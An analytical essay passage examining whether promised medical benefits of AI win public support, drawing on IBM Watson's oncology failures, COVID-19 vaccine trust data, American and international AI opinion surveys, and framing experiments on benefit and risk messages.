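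The University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center signed a contract with IBM in June 2012. The hospital wanted a software adviser that could read patients' records and medical literature, then help ordinary cancer doctors treat people as well as its own specialists did. According to university auditors' findings reported in CIO, a magazine for technology managers, the hospital extended the contract 12 times, and the project grew from one blood disease to several kinds of leukaemia and then lung cancer. In 2016 the hospital switched to a new electronic records system, which Watson, the IBM software behind the adviser, could not read. By September of that year no doctor had used the adviser to treat patients.

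The project cost $62.1 million, according to *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* in Becker's Hospital Review. Almost $40 million went to IBM and more than $21 million to the consultants PwC, nearly all of it without the board's approval. The auditors examined only contracts and spending, and stressed that they were not judging whether the software worked. IBM maintained that the pilot had succeeded. Lynda Chin, who had led the project, told STAT that the biggest obstacle was the lack of data from enough patients, which is also Javorsky's strongest objection to Amodei.

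IBM built a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. A couple of dozen of the hospital's doctors decided what Watson should recommend, although advertisements suggested that it drew conclusions from vast amounts of data. IBM's main evidence came from studies of how often Watson agreed with other doctors, which could show at most that it could repeat what doctors already did. Agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers but about 33% at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy Watson.

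STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes presentations that Andrew Norden, a deputy chief health officer at IBM, gave to colleagues in 2017. Watson's training cases were invented patients, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. In one example, Watson recommended bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed this had happened in a test, and the documents do not mention harm to any patient. IBM told Fortune (2018) that the account was neither accurate nor up to date, and that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genetics products.

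Norden told STAT that Watson, like parachutes, did not need a randomised trial. But in his internal presentation in June 2017, he acknowledged that the agreement studies were unlikely to produce bad results, and warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best" now that IBM was selling the system around the world.

This is the binding effect van Lente describes. IBM had promised so much that finding out whether Watson worked had become a commercial risk. The theory explains the customers less well. A doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that the hospital had bought the system "for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision", but could not use it for most patients. At least some buyers wanted a reputation for having advanced AI, whether or not they were sure it would work.

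IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022. Watson's failure is weak evidence about what current AI can do, because today's models are far more capable and do not depend on a few doctors' instructions. It is better evidence about companies' incentives. Some companies have since behaved better. For example, the study of OpenAI's assistant in Nairobi clinics reported that patients felt no better, even though doctors made fewer mistakes.

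### The vaccines that arrived on time

The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 are a better test of Amodei's view that actual cures would restore trust, because in the earlier cases the cures came late or for only a few people. The vaccines contain genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus, which trains the immune system to recognise it. In the spring of 2020, American officials hoped for a vaccine within 12 to 18 months. The FDA authorised one from Pfizer and BioNTech on 11 December 2020 and one from Moderna a week later. In trials with about 74,000 people altogether, each vaccine cut cases of illness by about 95%.

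Researchers disagree about how many lives the vaccines saved, but every major estimate is large. A team at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, or 19.8 million if official statistics had missed many deaths. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that the vaccines had prevented 2.5 million deaths by late 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. They assumed that infections were less deadly and vaccines less protective than the Imperial team had. Both estimates include vaccines that do not use mRNA, such as AstraZeneca's.

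At first the vaccine trial results won people over. In September 2020, 51% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they would definitely or probably get vaccinated. After Pfizer and Moderna announced their results, the figure rose to 60% in late November and 69% in February 2021, counting people who had already had a dose. About 80% of Americans eventually got at least one dose.

Trust in scientists and doctors, however, fell. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in medical scientists fell from 40% in November 2020 to 29% in December 2021, the year most Americans got vaccinated. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists generally fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, then recovered slightly. Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed about 443,000 adults and found that the share with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals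 fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024.

The vaccines' success did not secure lasting political support for the technology either. Donald Trump's first administration had paid for much of their development. In August 2025, under his second administration, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the government would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying the vaccines did not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Earlier that year, his department had cancelled Moderna's contract to develop a bird flu vaccine. The department said the August decision did not affect other uses of mRNA, which include experimental cancer vaccines.

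### Whether the vaccines caused the distrust

Something other than the vaccines may have caused the fall in trust, which would make these events weaker evidence against Amodei's theory. The pandemic also brought closed schools, lost jobs and changing official advice. In September 2021 Biden announced a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested, covering about 84 million people. The Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022, but many workers were already subject to other mandates. People may have resented being compelled, and politicians may have turned that resentment into a partisan cause.

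The differences between the parties support this. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in scientists rose from 14% in April 2020 to 38% in October 2023, while the share of Democrats changed little. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Republicans who thought it extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children halved from 52% in 2019 to 26% in 2024, while among Democrats it fell from 67% to 63%. Everyone had been offered the same vaccines, so the vaccines alone can't explain the difference.

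Some evidence counts against mandates in particular. A 2024 study of American states by Stephen Rains and Adam Richards found that mandates had not noticeably raised vaccination rates. People in states with mandates were later less likely to get COVID-19 boosters and flu vaccines than people in states that had banned such requirements. However, the states differ in many other ways. Studies in France, Italy and Canada also found that requiring proof of vaccination in public places led many more people to get a first dose.

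Partisanship can't be the whole explanation, though. Perlis and colleagues found that trust in doctors and hospitals fell in every group they examined. UNICEF reported in 2023 that belief in the importance of childhood vaccines fell during the pandemic in 52 of the 55 countries it studied, including Japan and South Korea, where American party politics had no direct influence.

Officials also promised more than the trials had shown. The trials measured whether vaccinated people became ill, and were not designed to test whether they could still spread the virus. In July 2021 Biden said that vaccinated people would not get COVID-19, but within months millions of them had. The vaccines still gave strong protection against death, but anyone who had believed Biden had reason to feel misled. Some young men also developed heart inflammation, a rare side effect that the trials had been too small to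 detect.

The public would probably welcome a cure for cancer more readily than it did these vaccines. Doctors would give the cure to sick people who wanted it, and nobody would need to make it compulsory, whereas governments pressed the vaccines on healthy people, partly to protect others. If compulsion caused much of the loss of trust, Amodei has some reason to expect a better reception for a cancer drug. People might still not welcome the AI that produced the drug, because even those who turned the drug down would have to live with the AI's effects on their jobs and towns.

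## What surveys show about medical hopes and views of AI

Most Americans expect AI to help medical research, but fewer than one in five expect it to be good for the country. The clearest evidence comes from two 2026 surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the full results.

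Annenberg asked people what effect AI would have over the next ten years, first on the country as a whole and then on 13 areas of life, seven in the first survey and six in the second. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a good effect than a bad one.

| Area | Positive | Negative | Net rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% | +41 |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% | −7 |
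| Education and skills | 29% | 40% | −11 |
| The economy | 19% | 38% | −19 |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% | −31 |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% | −46 |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% | −50 |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% | −63 |

Medicine rated far higher than any other area in the Annenberg survey, with 57% of both Democrats and Republicans expecting AI to have a good effect on it. The result depends partly on which areas Annenberg chose, since weather forecasting, for instance, might also have had a positive rating.

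The public's medical hopes for AI do not extend to mental health, which Amodei's forecast also covers. In Annenberg's survey, nearly three times as many Americans expected AI to harm mental health as expected it to help. Because the question also asked about "well-being", respondents may have been thinking of chatbots' effects on lonely teenagers rather than of new psychiatric drugs.

### Hope for medicine without hope for the country

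Annenberg asked about medical research only in February and March. In that survey, 17% of people expected AI's overall effect on the country to be positive, 42% expected it to be negative, and 32% expected equal amounts of good and harm. The exact share who expected AI to help medical research was 56.6%. Even if everyone who was positive overall was also hopeful about medicine, the share who were hopeful only about medicine was at least

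56.6% − 17.5% = 39.1%,

where 17.5% is the highest figure that rounds to 17%. So at least 39% of American adults, and more than two-thirds of those who are hopeful about medicine, expect AI to help medical research without expecting it to be good for the country overall. Overall views had hardly changed by June and July, when 18% were positive and 39% negative.

This doesn't prove that the same people expect AI to be *bad* for the country. The 57% who were hopeful about medicine and the 42% who were negative overall add up to 99%, so they could be entirely different people. Among people who often use AI, 72% were hopeful about medicine and 34% were negative overall, so at least one in twenty of them held both views. Many others probably belong to the third of the public who expect equal amounts of good and harm.

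The 39% are a serious problem for Altman's view that the industry has explained AI's benefits badly, because they already expect the medical benefit and still aren't positive about AI overall. He could reply that they underestimate it. Only 28% of Americans expected a "very positive" effect on medical research, and another 29% expected a "somewhat positive" one, which is much less than an end to cancer. Annenberg asked whether AI would help, but not how much.

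Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) reports both groups' expectations for the next 20 years. Comparing them is useful because AI experts have presumably heard the full case for medical AI.

| | AI experts | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Positive effect on the country overall | 56% | 17% |
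| Difference | 28 points | 27 points |

Experts are much more hopeful than the public about AI's effects on both medicine and the country, but the gap between their medical hopes and their overall view is almost exactly the same as the public's. At least a quarter of experts think AI will improve medical care but don't expect it to be good for the country on balance. The public's overall view might improve if it became as hopeful about medicine as experts are, but these figures can't show whether it would, because experts also differ from the public in their incomes, their jobs and their reasons for choosing to work on AI.

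### What people mention without prompting

People who agree when a pollster asks whether AI will help medicine may not otherwise think about it. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, in which 57% rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high, including 15% who rated both as high.

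Pew then asked people to explain their ratings in their own words. Of the 25% who saw high benefits, 41% mentioned saving time and effort, and another 23% said AI would expand what people and technology can do. The second category includes faster progress in science and medicine but also easier access to information, so at most about 6% of all adults volunteered scientific or medical progress, the kind of benefit that AI companies put first.

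Among people who rated the risks of AI as high, the most common explanation, given by 27%, was that AI weakens human abilities and relationships, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. Another 17% worried about whether people could control AI. This complicates the idea that the public mainly resents its loss of control. The worry about weakened abilities is also hard to answer with medical promises, because a cure for Alzheimer's disease would not give parents a reason to doubt that chatbots are stopping children from learning to write.

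### Few people want AI to arrive sooner

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
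| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The promises of cures from Amodei, Hassabis and Altman mostly came later, when the overall figure was flat. Perhaps few people noticed the promises, or perhaps the promises offset some other worry that would have raised concern. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71% between 2024 and 2026.

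Although total concern stayed flat, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. In Annenberg's survey, 63% of the older group were hopeful about medical research, compared with 43% of the younger group. People in their fifties have more reason than people in their twenties to want a cure for cancer soon, so medical hope may contribute to the difference in concern. But young people also have most of their working lives ahead of them, and 73% of them now expect AI to eliminate jobs.

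Very few people at any age seem to worry that AI will come too late. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, and only 2% thought it was too slow. Even so, more than half expected AI to help medical research, according to Annenberg's first survey, which began the same week. The argument that every year of delay means more deaths may still be correct, but the public doesn't currently think about AI that way. People who expect medical gains may think AI is already advancing fast enough to provide them, or that narrow medical AI will provide them.

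### AI in the laboratory and AI in the clinic

A person can want AI to discover drugs and still not want it to make a diagnosis. In Kennedy and colleagues' survey, 66% of Americans said AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines, including 31% who wanted a big one. Only 46% supported at least a small role for AI in giving people mental health support. The same people gave both answers to the same question, so differences in wording or sampling can't explain the gap. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 85% accepted a role for AI in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those who had not gone beyond high school.

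Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in health care. Respondents were almost evenly split, with 43% saying more good and 45% more harm. Annenberg's survey, which ended the same week, found a 57% to 16% split in AI's favor on medical research. Some of this difference must come from the questions, because Annenberg offered "equal" as an answer, while Quinnipiac made people choose a side or volunteer that they didn't know. Health care is also broader than medical research, and includes insurance decisions, medical records and conversations with doctors, where many people don't want AI. Quinnipiac's respondents were still more positive about AI in health care than in their daily lives, where 55% expected it to do more harm than good and 34% the reverse.

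Quinnipiac also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this as a sign of low trust in AI. Wanting both might equally be a sensible choice, since the question doesn't say that the AI alone is more accurate than an AI and a human working together. The Swedish breast-screening trial successfully tested roughly that combination.

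Americans also want to know when AI is used in their care. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 72% said it was extremely or very important that a doctor tell them about any use of AI in their care. About 80% wanted to know if AI was analysing their scans, making a diagnosis or explaining their laboratory results, and 56% wanted to know even if it was only scheduling an appointment. Most (63%) wanted more say over the use of AI in their care, while 21% were content with the say they had.

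Only 16% said a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% didn't know. This matters for Amodei's theory that real medical results will win the public's trust, because a woman whose cancer AI helped find on a mammogram can't credit AI if nobody told her it was used. If companies and hospitals want people to judge AI by its results, they will have to tell patients when AI is used, including when it makes a mistake.

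### Opposition to data centres rose while views of AI stayed the same

The largest change between the two Annenberg surveys concerned data centres, not medicine. In four months, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that views of AI's effect on the country barely changed in the same period. Opposition rose by about the same amount among people who took part in both surveys, so the change isn't due to a different set of respondents.

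Annenberg's results for particular groups show how loosely medical hope is connected to accepting a data centre.

| Group | AI will help medical research | AI will be good for the country | Oppose a local data centre, Feb–March | Oppose a local data centre, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 57% | 17% | 49% | 61% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 31% | 11% | 53% | 64% |
| Used it a few times or less | 52% | 15% | 48% | 60% |
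| Used it many times or almost daily | 72% | 23% | 48% | 60% |
| Aged 18–29 | 43% | 9% | 58% | 70% |
| Aged 65 or over | 63% | 21% | 41% | 57% |
| Democrats | 57% | 13% | 57% | 69% |
| Republicans | 57% | 21% | 39% | 54% |

(The first two columns of percentages are from February and March.)

Heavy users of AI are more than twice as likely as non-users to expect it to help medicine, and are more positive about its effect on the country. Yet they oppose local data centres almost as much as non-users do. Democrats and Republicans have the same hopes for medicine but differ by 15 points or more on data centres. Only the comparison by age fits the idea that medical hope reduces opposition, and the effect didn't last. People aged 65 or over were among the most hopeful about medicine, but their opposition rose by 16 points in four months.

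These figures suggest that many people in Saline Township could have believed Altman's promise of a cure and still opposed the data centre, because they objected for other reasons. Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. When it offered opponents three reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Supporters could choose jobs, tax revenue or the prospect of a technology hub, and 77% chose jobs. Quinnipiac didn't offer medical research as a reason for support, so the poll doesn't show how many people would have chosen it.

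### Trust in the people who build AI

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Even so, 65% of respondents in Annenberg's first survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% said the government had done too little. People who are convinced of AI's benefits often still want tighter rules, so the promise of cures may not persuade them to oppose regulation.

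The polling company Blue Rose Research asked more detailed questions about trust on behalf of America Is All In, a coalition that campaigns for action on climate change. Its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trusted technology companies "a lot or some" to do the right thing in developing AI. People agreed by 69% to 17% that decisions about AI shouldn't be left to a small group of private companies. 64% thought things in America were rigged for the elite, while 26% thought they were mostly fair.

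Blue Rose concludes in one slide that people fear elites will benefit from AI at everyone else's expense. This is plausible, but none of the questions in the presentation were about who would gain from AI. The nearest evidence comes from an exercise in which people saw pairs of complaints about data centres and picked the more worrying one. They picked the complaint that data centres benefit large technology companies more than the community 53% of the time it appeared, barely above the average of 50%, and higher electricity bills 64% of the time. The client also has an interest in how companies power data centres, and the presentation highlights that 53% of people would support a local one that ran on wind or solar power, compared with 31% for coal or gas.

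In Blue Rose's polling, 78% of Americans had a favourable opinion of Google and 76% of Amazon, so they don't dislike technology companies in general. OpenAI was slightly unpopular, with 29% favourable and 36% unfavourable, and 79% had not heard enough about Anthropic to say. People evidently like Google's search engine and Amazon's deliveries without trusting the industry to make good decisions about AI. Amodei, whom Gavin Baker blamed for the backlash, can bear only limited responsibility for it, since most Americans knew little about Anthropic in December 2025.

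Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI scientists' work is causing unintended consequences. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared views of the three groups using a national panel of adults surveyed between 2023 and 2025. They measured how far people saw each group as credible, prudent, unbiased, willing to correct its mistakes and beneficial to society. Telling people about more benefits wouldn't directly address their concern about unintended consequences, but evidence of caution might. Politics and media habits were much less closely related to people's views of AI scientists than to their views of climate scientists, so there may still be time to change minds before opinion splits along party lines.

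### More optimistic countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries by the French polling company Ipsos, finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans are more likely to feel nervous about it.

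In Malaysia, 70% of people told Ipsos that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, and the figure for China was higher, according to Malay Mail (2026). In addition, 82% of Malaysians said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with an average of 62% across the countries surveyed. But they were less sure that AI would improve the job market or the national economy. Even in a very optimistic country, people distinguish between AI's benefits to them and its effects on society. Ipsos surveys people online, so its samples in countries such as Malaysia and China tend to be more urban and better educated than the population, which probably makes the results somewhat more optimistic.

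Malaysia shows that people can be enthusiastic about AI without first being told it will cure cancer. Malaysians' optimism may come from useful products, fast economic growth or more trust in government, but these surveys can't separate these causes.

People in many countries commonly judge each use of AI separately, as Europeans did with biotechnology. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and reports, 28% of which covered the United States. They found that people tend to be more supportive of AI when they see it as helping a human, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement or threaten their rights, as in surveillance.

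### How far to trust the percentages

Small changes in a survey's wording can shift answers about AI from hopeful to fearful. When Blue Rose asked people whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI, optimists led by 44% to 41%. When it asked whether AI that became more intelligent than humans would be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful, 17% said beneficial and 69% said harmful. Its closing summary presents the second result as a view of "AI's rise" in general, although the question was only about AI more intelligent than humans. The difference matters for the promise of cures, because Amodei expects them to come from AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners. People who hope that "AI" will help medicine may be imagining a much more limited tool, such as software that reads mammograms.

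Research!America, an alliance that campaigns for medical research, has asked people several times since 2020 to choose between two statements, that AI has "tremendous potential to bring about advancements that will improve my life" or that it presents "significant risks to my quality of life" through lost jobs, lost privacy or abuse of data. Its *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that the share choosing the first fell from about 52% in 2020 to 43% in 2026, while the share choosing the second rose from about 33% to 49%.

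A person can believe both statements. The second names three specific harms but the first names no specific benefit, so more people might have picked the first if it had mentioned new cancer treatments. The change over time is more reliable than the share of people who chose each statement in any one survey, because the wording stayed the same. Research!America attributes the change to people becoming better informed, but its figures don't show this. Annenberg found that people who used AI more were less negative about its effect on the country, and that how much they had heard about AI made no difference once use was taken into account.

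Many of these opinions are also not very firm. Annenberg asked the same people the same questions four months apart, and the correlation between their answers was 0.64 for AI's effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answer was no guide to the second. Some people had changed their minds, but others were probably giving whichever answer came to them that day. The national figures were stable, as the average of many unsteady answers can be, but a person who tells a pollster that AI will help medical research may not have thought about it before or be much attached to the idea.

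It is hard to tell from any of these surveys whether medical hope causes people to support AI. In Annenberg's results, the groups that use AI most are both more hopeful about medicine and more positive about AI overall. Medical hope might make them more positive, or people who like AI for other reasons might expect it to do well at everything, including medicine. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults and linked views of AI to experience with ChatGPT, general trust in science and a preference for innovation over caution. Any of these could produce both medical hope and support for AI.

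Pew Research Center (2026) reports that people who are more concerned about AI are far less likely to use chatbots for health. This may be because useful medical advice reduces people's concern, or because concerned people avoid asking a chatbot.

Hope for medical advances may also raise support for AI more than its low overall ratings suggest. Without that hope, perhaps only 10% of Americans would expect AI to be good for the country, rather than 17%, which would mean that the hope of cures already accounts for much of AI's support. Or the figure might still be 17%, because people who expect AI to take their jobs and privacy give medicine little weight in their overall judgment. The Annenberg results are consistent with both possibilities.

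## What experiments show about benefit messages

Framing experiments, unlike surveys, can show whether hearing about AI's benefits makes people like it more. Researchers randomly assign who reads which message, so any later difference in opinion that is too large to be chance must come from the messages. The experiments so far suggest that good news about AI raises support only slightly, if at all, and that bad news often changes opinion more.

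### How good news could reduce fear

Hearing about a technology's benefits can make it seem safer, even if nobody mentions its dangers. Psychologists attribute this to the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the benefits and the risks of a technology by whether it gives them a good or a bad feeling. People usually rate a technology as safer the more useful they think it is. Yet the dangerous technologies that stay in use tend to be useful, because people give up dangerous ones that aren't.

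In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested whether people judge risks and benefits from a general feeling. In one experiment, students who had to answer quickly were more likely to rate useful things as safe, which suggests that they relied on such a feeling when they had no time to think. In another, students read a short text about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Those whose text said that the benefits were high, but gave no information about risk, tended to lower their estimates of the risks.

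If the same is true of AI, a message about cures should also make people less worried about jobs and surveillance. That would help AI companies greatly, because they would not have to answer each objection separately. But it would happen only if people have one overall feeling about AI. Annenberg's respondents were far more hopeful about AI's effect on medical research than about its effect on privacy. If people have separate feelings about separate uses, good news about cancer may not change their views on privacy.

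The effect of a message also depends on who delivers it. In 2000 the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that people who knew little about a hazard relied more on trust in those responsible for it when judging its risks and benefits. Hardly anyone can judge for themselves whether AI will soon prevent Alzheimer's disease, so most listeners have to decide whether to believe the speaker. Most Americans have little confidence in AI companies, and some may assume that an executive who promises cures is exaggerating to sell shares.

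### General praise for AI

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested a one-sentence benefit message on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read a sentence claiming that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A second group instead read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. The researchers then asked whether people supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. They combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 4, with 4 the most favourable to AI.

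| Message | Average support for AI (0–4) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.50 |
| Benefits | 2.59 |
| Dangers | 2.41 |
| Both | 2.55 |

People who read a sentence about benefits were slightly more supportive than people who read one about dangers, and that was the only statistically significant difference between the groups. Neither sentence alone had a detectable effect compared with no message.

The benefit sentence may still have had an effect. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, its true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 0.03 points to a gain of 0.21. To detect an effect of 0.09 reliably, the researchers would have needed about 1,600 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had.

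Bingaman and colleagues also showed some people pictures. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the benefit sentence with images of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the danger sentence with images of killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. These are the two extremes of 16 combinations, so chance probably exaggerates the gap. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves.

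One vague sentence is a weak test of how well benefit messages can work. The researchers note that in nanotechnology studies, messages about specific benefits or risks to individuals may have had stronger effects than messages about society in general. A cure for a disease that runs in the reader's family is much more specific than solving "many of the world's problems". The experiment also took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, when many people had not thought much about AI.

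Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen tested the effects of whole articles in an experiment in May 2024. On seven-point scales, an article about AI's benefits raised people's opinion of its impact by 0.40 points and their support for developing it by 0.24. An article about its risks lowered them by 0.80 and 0.67. The paper's text gives identical effects for two different outcomes, which may be a mistake, so the general pattern is more certain than the exact figures.

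The benefits article did not reduce demand for regulation. A reader can become slightly more positive about AI and still want the same rules for it, as many of the most hopeful people in Annenberg's survey did. This is evidence against the idea that talk of cures will win support for lighter regulation.

### When a benefit in one area doesn't improve the view of AI

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested whether good news about one use of AI improves people's view of its other uses. The experiment was about the environment rather than medicine, but it is closely relevant to why people who expect cures from AI don't want more of it.

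The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about how AI can save energy, to read about how much energy AI consumes, or to read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. Reading about savings raised the average by 20.5 points and reading about consumption lowered it by 29.4, so both messages clearly changed people's minds about the subject they covered.

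The positive message improved people's opinion of AI as a whole much less. It raised their rating of AI's effect on humanity by only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance, while the negative message lowered that rating by 10.5. The positive message also made no detectable difference to how people expected AI to affect their own lives or work. If the affect heuristic had been strong here, good news about energy should have made people more hopeful about these effects too.

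The positive message worked better when the researchers asked about products and policies close to its subject. It raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points and made people more interested in buying AI thermostats, fridges and washing machines. Messages about cures might similarly persuade people to support spending on medical AI without making them more willing to accept frontier AI or a data centre.

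But some of the goodwill may have spread to other uses of AI. People who read the positive message were 8 points more willing to pay for a premium chatbot, although chatbots have nothing to do with heating buildings. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers partly treat all AI as one thing. This result could also be due to chance, because the researchers measured many outcomes. They may also have missed a real improvement in people's view of AI's effect on humanity, since a rough calculation from the reported result gives a range from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 8.

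The messages had small effects on support for regulation. The negative message increased support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points, and the positive message reduced it by 4.2. The paper's summary presents both as findings, but the reduction was not statistically significant when the researchers combined the two versions of the positive message.

### Why bad news seems to have more effect

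The three experiments used different scales, so the table shows each effect as a percentage of its scale's full range.

| Outcome | Benefit message | Risk message |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI, single sentences, 2020 | +2% | −2% |
| View of AI's impact, articles, 2024 | +7% | −13% |
| Support for developing AI, articles, 2024 | +4% | −11% |
| View of AI's effect on the environment, 2025 | +10% | −15% |
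| View of AI's effect on humanity, environmental messages, 2025 | +1% | −5% |

The risk message had the larger effect in the two more recent experiments, but not in the first. Psychologists have found in many settings that people give more weight to bad news than to good. That could explain the difference, but there are at least two other explanations.

The positive and negative messages may not have been equally strong. Brodeur and colleagues' positive text was mostly about saving energy in buildings, while their negative text was about AI in general. They acknowledge that this difference may be why only the negative text affected wider views of AI. A fair comparison would need messages that are equally broad and equally believable.

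People may also already know more about AI's benefits than its harms. More than half of Americans expect AI to help medical research, so many of them would learn nothing new from reading that it will. A message about a harm they had never considered could change their opinion more, even if they gave good and bad news the same weight.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI's risks on 1,063 people. Threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and the threat to humanity's existence had the least in every demographic group. This complicates Gavin Baker's complaint that Amodei's warnings turned Americans against AI. Warnings in general may be powerful, but the catastrophic ones Amodei is known for seem less effective than worries about jobs and children, which people can have without hearing from him.

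Most families have some experience of cancer, so the promise of a cure should be more persuasive than a general claim about progress. But the cure is still a forecast, while people can already see a higher electricity bill or a child using a chatbot to do homework.

### Messages about medicine

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German experiments conducted in August 2025. In the first, 862 people read one of two versions of a news article about a study in which a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors had. One version emphasised AI's benefits and its supporting role, while the other emphasised uncertainty, possible harm and the question of who would be accountable. People who read the hopeful version trusted AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale.

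Without a neutral version, the experiment can't show whether the hopeful article increased trust or the worrying one reduced it. The researchers also varied how the article described the chatbot, and the figure of 0.43 applies only to readers who got a plain description. The paper's estimates imply that when the chatbot was described as warm and empathetic, trust was only about 0.03 points higher with the hopeful article than with the worrying one, and when it was described as precise and objective, trust was about 0.05 points lower. Averaged across all three descriptions, trust was about 0.14 points higher with the hopeful article.

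Perhaps readers who had a specific reason to trust the chatbot, such as its precision, did not also need the hopeful tone. Silva Luna and colleagues think the descriptions reassured people mainly when the article was about risks. If so, a company might gain as much by explaining how a medical system works and how accurate it is as by praising AI.

In the second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or worrying article about AI and labour shortages. They then asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces, devices that let people control machines with signals from their brains. The hopeful article had no detectable direct effect on trust in the chatbot. It made people slightly less afraid, and people who were less afraid trusted the chatbot more. That fits the affect heuristic, but the reduction in fear accounted for only 0.05 points of trust. Hope made no difference in either experiment.

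Both German experiments measured whether people trusted AI as a source of scientific information. A person may trust a chatbot's answer about a rash without wanting anyone to build more powerful AI.

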